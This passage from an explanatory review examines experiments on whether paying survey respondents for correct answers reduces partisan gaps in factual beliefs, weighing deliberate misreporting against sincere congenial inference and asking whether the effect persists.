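For half of the 2008 respondents, the questions mentioned President Bush, for example by giving the size of the federal debt when he took office. Without payment or an appeal, mentioning him made answers somewhat more partisan. Payment and the appeal also had only about half as much effect on these questions, though this difference could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.23). Prior and colleagues advise researchers to leave such references out. In 2004, the question about the federal debt mentioned Bush to everyone, yet payment had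 a larger effect on it than on any other question that year. The 2008 figures in the table come only from people whose questions did not mention him, so they may overstate the effect of payment and the appeal on questions that do.

The treatments worked better on people who knew more about politics, which Prior and colleagues measured with a quiz on facts such as who was Speaker of the House. In the control group, people with higher scores gave more biased answers about the economy, which is surprising if they were better informed. Payment and the appeal removed this pattern but made no difference to people with low scores. This fits the model by Bullock and colleagues, in which payment has the most effect on partisans who have good reason to think the congenial answer is wrong. Payment for correct answers has little effect on people who have no idea which answer is right, and Prior and colleagues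 did not pay anyone for saying "don't know."

### Could people have looked up the answers?

Paying for correct answers in an online survey gives people a reason to look them up. If people did so, a smaller gap between Democrats and Republicans would show only that both had found the same answers online. To limit searching, Bullock and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per question in 2008 and no more than 30 in 2012. They also included questions so obscure that a correct answer would suggest cheating, such as the price of gold on January 18, 1980. In 2008, 1 percent of people answered the gold question correctly with or without the lottery, and 3 percent in each group knew the year Bangladesh became independent.

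After the 2012 survey, the researchers asked people whether they had looked anything up and promised that the answer would not affect their bonus. Only 20 of the 795 partisans said they had. Some may have lied, but if many people had looked things up, the paid answers should have been more accurate than the unpaid ones, and they were not.

Prior and colleagues allowed more time: 60 seconds in 2004, and in 2008 45 seconds followed by another 45 for people who had not answered. That is enough for a quick search, so they repeated the 2008 analysis without the slower answers. The effects of payment and the appeal were about the same even when they kept only answers given within 35 seconds. The effects also did not differ detectably between people with fast internet connections and people whose equipment would have made searching difficult. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain either team's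 results.

### Why both teams saw good news for democracy

Some defenses of democracy require only that voters reward a government when things go well and vote it out when they go badly, which even people who know nothing about policy can do. But if supporters of each party disagree about the facts, a president who lowers unemployment will get little credit from opponents, and so has less reason to try.

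Bullock and colleagues argue that surveys exaggerate this danger. Unemployment changes by 0.9 points or more in only about a quarter of years, so a partisan gap of that size could hide most year-to-year changes. A gap of 0.2 points would matter much less, because unemployment changes by at least that much in over 80 percent of years. They also found that factual answers predicted votes less well when a lottery gave people a reason to be accurate. Without the lottery, answers that were one standard deviation more Democratic went with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama in 2008. With the lottery, the figure was 13 points. Part of the apparent link between beliefs and votes may therefore come from people using both answers to support their party.

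Prior and colleagues call their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy." They argue that partisans who can acknowledge an unwelcome fact when they try may also use it when they vote. They concede that partisans might ignore unwelcome facts they know, but think this is less harmful than believing something false, because it leaves some room for doubt.

This optimism depends on how hard people try to be accurate when nobody is paying them. Bullock and Lenz note that researchers don't know whether voters care enough about accuracy to overcome the biases that appear in surveys. They add that congenial inference would be more worrying than deliberate misreporting, because voters may also make such inferences when choosing a candidate. The "don't know" answers aren't very reassuring either, because a voter who doesn't know whether unemployment rose or fell can't reward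 a president for reducing it, even if the other party's voters are just as unsure.

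## Later tests of payment: how large the effect is, what it changes and whether it lasts

In the founding experiments, small payments removed about half of the partisan gap. Most later experiments have found smaller reductions. In a 2026 paper in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 American studies from 25 articles and preprints, with about 71,000 respondents in total. He collected the raw data, scored every study in the same way and averaged the results. The average answers of Democrats and Republicans differed by 19 percent of the scale without treatment and by 14 percent with it, a reduction of about a quarter.

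### How much payment does, and for whom

That average covers several techniques. The 23 pay-for-correct treatments reduced partisan bias by about six points on a 100-point scale, or by a third. Requests and pledges to answer honestly or accurately reduced it by about two points. So did letting people first state the opinion they might otherwise express through a factual answer.

The true effect of payment may be smaller than a third. Graham told Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, that about 40 percent of the published estimates in this field are null and that there are probably more null results nobody knows about. But a payment may be too weak to stop all expressive responding, so surveys could contain more of it than the payment effect suggests.

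There is little sign that larger payments work better, as they should if weak payments were the problem. Two experiments have varied the amount, and Graham finds neither convincing on this point. One was the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues. In the other, which Malka and Adelman describe, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar offered either 25 cents or a dollar per correct answer. On questions about immigrant crime, climate change and voter fraud, the partisan gap averaged 32 points without payment. The smaller payment reduced it by 9 points and the larger one by 6. Neither payment reduced the gap on questions about COVID-19.

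Payment and other treatments reduced the gap by 21 percent among strong partisans and 27 percent among weak ones. The reduction should have been larger among strong partisans, since they should have the most to gain from a partisan answer. Education made little difference either, and if anything the least educated responded slightly more. This seems to conflict with the finding by Prior and colleagues that payment worked best on people who knew more about politics, although years of schooling are only a rough guide to political knowledge. Graham points out that both main explanations for expressive responding predict larger effects among strong partisans and the educated, so these results support neither.

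### Misreporting or sincere inference

The two explanations are deliberate misreporting and congenial inference, and payment could reduce either.

Some people certainly do misreport their beliefs. Malka and Adelman describe an experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of people who had not voted. It is hard to see how anyone could reach that answer sincerely. But few political facts are visible in a photograph, so we can't infer from this how common misreporting is on other questions.

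Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, used the timing of payment to get at the problem. They showed people an invented study of cities that had or had not banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns. One version had these results:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

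Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and in 84 percent of those without one, so the data favor the ban, though at a glance it looks harmful because 223 is the largest number. In the other version the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the conclusion. People then had to say which result the data supported, whether or not they believed the study. Once people could no longer go back to the table, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that a correct answer would earn them 10 cents. The payment therefore couldn't make them read the table more carefully.

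In the first two experiments, people who were good with numbers read the table correctly more often when it supported their views. Without payment, the difference was 12 points among supporters of concealed carry and 14 among opponents. With payment, it was 14 points among supporters and disappeared among opponents. A third experiment, which used only tables that contradicted participants' views, showed the same pattern more weakly. Payment raised correct answers from 26 to 33 percent among opponents and left supporters at about 33 percent.

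Khanna and Sood conclude that some of what looks like biased learning is biased reporting, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the first two experiments, the difference between supporters and opponents could well be chance (p ≈ 0.08, calculated from their standard errors). Averaged over both groups, payment reduced the bias by about 5 points, with a margin of error of 11. Late payment also doesn't isolate lying, because someone who was unsure what the table had shown might have guessed more evenhandedly for 10 cents. Graham adds that the technique works only on the first question in a survey, since people surprised by one payment will expect another.

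Another approach is to watch what people do before they answer. Peterson and Iyengar had 2,700 people judge statements such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election." *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) reports that people first chose one of five articles on the topic to read: one from a left-leaning source, one from a right-leaning source, one from a specialist source and two from mainstream news outlets. People who could earn money for correct answers were just as likely as the others to choose a partisan source.

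Dolan writes that payment reduced the gap in beliefs "only slightly," while Malka and Adelman put the reduction at about a third, which is typical of payment experiments. Payment did not change which articles people chose. Graham takes this as evidence against one form of congenial inference, in which people gather one-sided information, and so as evidence for misreporting. But a Republican who thinks Fox News is the most accurate source would choose it whether or not she was trying to be accurate, and payment gives her no reason to change her mind about which sources to trust.

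Graham's experiment, which Dolan reports, took place in April and May 2025, after Trump had returned to office and Republicans and Democrats had swapped their views of the economy. More than 2,800 people predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. Without payment, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. With a $2 bonus for a correct answer, the difference was 0.38, and the change was not significant. People in the payment group took longer and looked up more information, so the money did motivate them. Yet the thoughts they wrote down before answering were about as partisan as other participants'. Most of the gap in this experiment therefore seems to have been sincere.

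### Payment and the judgment of evidence

Four experiments that Steve Rathje and colleagues published in 2023 come closer to measuring motivated skepticism itself. In them, 3,364 Americans judged 16 real news headlines, half of them true and half false. Half of the headlines suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for judging the headlines as fact-checkers had.

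In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 1.91 more headlines that suited their politics than headlines that did not. Payment reduced this gap by 31 percent, to 1.31. Almost all of the change came from true news that favored the other side. People accepted 38 percent of these headlines without payment and 52 percent with it. Across all four experiments, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, including those that suited the reader.

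Payment therefore reduced unwarranted doubt about unwelcome news without making people more critical of welcome news, as Koehler's interpretation suggests a remedy must. People may also have been guessing what fact-checkers would say. A true headline often carries the name of a well-known news organization, and a Republican who distrusts *The New York Times* may still expect fact-checkers to rate its headlines as true. The effects looked smaller when the researchers removed the sources, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

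They addressed the same worry by replacing the money with a short text about how much people value accuracy and a promise of feedback at the end. This raised acceptance of unwelcome true headlines from 35 to 44 percent, compared with 49 percent for payment. Since the text offered no reward for agreeing with fact-checkers, guesswork probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the text did not significantly reduce partisan bias overall.

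Competing motives also matter. In the second experiment, some participants earned money for predicting which headlines their own party would like, and then more money for judging accuracy. They did not tell true headlines from false ones significantly better than people who were paid for neither. Social media users have a similar mix of motives, but they are rarely paid for accuracy.

Khanna and Sood measured motivated skepticism most directly. After reporting what the gun study showed, people rated how convincing it was and how well the researchers had done it. Payment for reporting the result correctly made these ratings more biased. Someone who has admitted that the data favor a ban she opposes can still protect her view by deciding that the study was poor. Khanna and Sood had predicted this, and they describe bias as having a "whack-a-mole nature." They did not pay for the ratings, because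 there is no correct answer to how convincing a study is. This is a basic limit on payment as a remedy, since it can reward people for reporting what a study found but cannot easily reward them for judging it fairly.

Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, avoided the limit by using evidence whose strength participants knew. He asked 990 people how likely it was that certain political statements were true, such as that median household income fell by more than 4 percent in Obama's first term. They then received four hints from a computer, one at a time, knowing that each had a three-in-four chance of being right. After each hint, they estimated the likelihood again. The payment rule gave them the best chance of winning money if they reported their true belief.

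By Bayes' theorem, a hint that is right three times out of four should multiply the odds of what it indicates by 3. People multiplied those odds by about 3.2 when the hint agreed with their first belief (106 percent of the proper effect on the logarithm of the odds), but by only about 1.9 when it disagreed (59 percent). They gave contrary evidence too little weight even though they knew how reliable it was and stood to lose money.

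Everyone in this experiment was paid, so it can't show whether payment reduced the bias, only that a good deal of bias can remain when payment is offered before people see the evidence, which is when Kunda thought accuracy motives should help. It is less clear whether the bias was motivated. In a second experiment, Hill found a similar though somewhat smaller bias when people judged the length of a winter day in Qatar, which hardly anyone can have cared about. Democrats and Republicans were also no more biased than the sample as a whole after Hill accounted for their initial beliefs.

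The bias also did not stop them from learning. Income had in fact fallen that much under Obama. Before any hints, Republicans thought this 63 percent likely and Democrats 50 percent. After four hints, Republicans thought it 74 percent likely and Democrats 70 percent.

### When most of the gap survives

Payment should have the least effect when people have no better answer to give. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested this with claims that people were unlikely to have seen before. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, rewrote each as a short message and reversed half of them to make them false. In three experiments, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged whether the messages were true.

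In the first experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake. This reduced the ideological difference by 34 percent. In the second, the stakes were 15 times as high, and the difference fell by 22 percent. Paid participants in that experiment gave up an average of 57 percent of the bonus they could have earned. The researchers changed recruitment platforms between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment size, but it doesn't support the idea that people would have answered more accurately for more money.

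The third experiment tested whether participants relied on their politics only when they were unsure. They neither won nor lost money for calling a message false, but could do either for calling it true. Under the harshest terms, a participant gained 50 cents if a message called true was true and lost $1.50 if it was false, so the bet was worth taking only for someone more than 75 percent sure. Bias fell by 39 percent on true messages and 44 percent on false ones, so more than half of it remained. Stein and colleagues conclude that many people were confident in their mistaken beliefs.

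That conclusion seems right for many participants, though some may not have worked out the odds. It contrasts with the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, where people chose "don't know" for nearly half of their answers when that answer earned them money. The questions may explain the difference. Few people have any idea what the exact change in unemployment was, but a claim about immigration or gender fits or conflicts with a person's whole worldview. The bias that remains despite payment here may also come from prior beliefs alone, without any wish to protect them.

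Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, roughly half of whom had taken the first survey. Some received a fixed payment, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their inflation forecast proved accurate. Payment for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by 75 percent before the election and 66 percent after Trump took office. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan disagreement to "cheap talk," meaning answers people give because they lose nothing by giving them.

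How can this be squared with Graham's null result from about the same time? Part of the answer may be extreme forecasts. The researchers measured the distance between the parties by how far one party's forecasts would have to move, in total, to match the other's, and a few very high forecasts can add a lot to that. In March 2025 unpaid Democrats expected 14.9 percent inflation on average, but their median forecast was only 5 percent. Payment reduced the gap between the party averages from 16.5 to 6.9 points. It reduced the gap between the medians from 3.2 to 2.0 points, or 38 percent, which is close to what other payment experiments have found. (Before the election the medians were only a point apart without payment and almost equal with it.)

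Some of the extreme forecasts may have been careless rather than partisan. Before the election, independents, who had no party to support, also gave much lower forecasts when they were paid for accuracy, averaging 3.4 percent instead of 8.4 percent. Rholes and Wabitsch have good evidence that payment makes inflation forecasts more sensible, but weaker evidence that partisans had been hiding what they really expected.

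### Which answer do people act on?

Prior and colleagues hoped that people who can give an unwelcome answer for money might also use that knowledge when they vote. Malka and Adelman disagree, because in everyday life people have strong personal and social reasons to side with their party, and nobody pays them to do otherwise. If they are right, people's unpaid answers are the better guide to what they will do, and their paid answers have little bearing on it.

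In an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews, everyone could earn money for correct answers. Some participants answered alone. Others voted in groups and earned the money only if a majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 points among those who answered alone and 13 among those who voted. As in a real election, a single vote seldom decides the result, so a voter loses little by giving a partisan answer.

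Malka and Adelman also argue that people who accept an unwelcome fact can easily keep it from changing their political views. Martin Bisgaard found that partisans often accepted unwelcome economic news and then changed their minds about whether the government was responsible for it. The harsher ratings that Khanna and Sood's paid respondents gave the gun study fit the same pattern.

Graham replies that this confuses belief with behavior. Malka and Adelman suggest that Trump supporters who insincerely say the 2020 election was stolen will probably act like those who believe it. Graham argues that even if they do, a survey that counts them as believers overstates how many people believe the claim. He also thinks it is too early to say whether paid or unpaid answers matter more in general. If the unpaid answer comes from congenial inference, the same reasoning may well shape a vote, and researchers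 would want to measure it. If it is a deliberate misreport, the paid answer is the better measure of belief.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of a survey. Malka and Adelman have the stronger argument so far about predicting votes, but none of their evidence comes from tracking the same people from a paid answer to a later political choice.

### Whether the effect lasts

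Prior et al. and Bullock et al. measured the effect of payment within a single survey, usually seconds or minutes after offering it. Apparently no one has paid people for correct answers and later asked them the same questions without payment, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. Rholes and Wabitsch did survey many people twice, six months apart, but they used the second survey to compare payment schemes, not to see whether an earlier payment still affected unpaid answers.

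Some evidence suggests that the effect of payment doesn't spread far, even within a survey. After judging each headline, participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues said how likely they would be to share it, but they weren't paid for this answer. In three of the four experiments, payment for accuracy did not significantly improve what they were willing to share. Across all four, the improvement was only 0.10 standard deviations. Sharing is a different decision from believing, but if payment had made people more careful in general, it would probably have had a larger effect on the very next question.

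Paying people to learn might have more lasting effects, since they can keep the knowledge after the payments stop. Stagnaro (2025) took this approach in *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization*, giving people an incentive to learn facts about gun control.

The nearest evidence on what happens after payments end comes from a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for about a month in 2020. Shortly afterwards, these viewers differed from a control group in some of their factual beliefs and political attitudes. About two months later, most of the differences had faded and most of the viewers had gone back to their old viewing habits. The fading shows how quickly people can return to their earlier views once the new information stops. But Broockman and Kalla paid people to watch different news, not to give correct answers,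 so their experiment doesn't show whether paying people for accuracy would leave them any fairer toward evidence they dislike.
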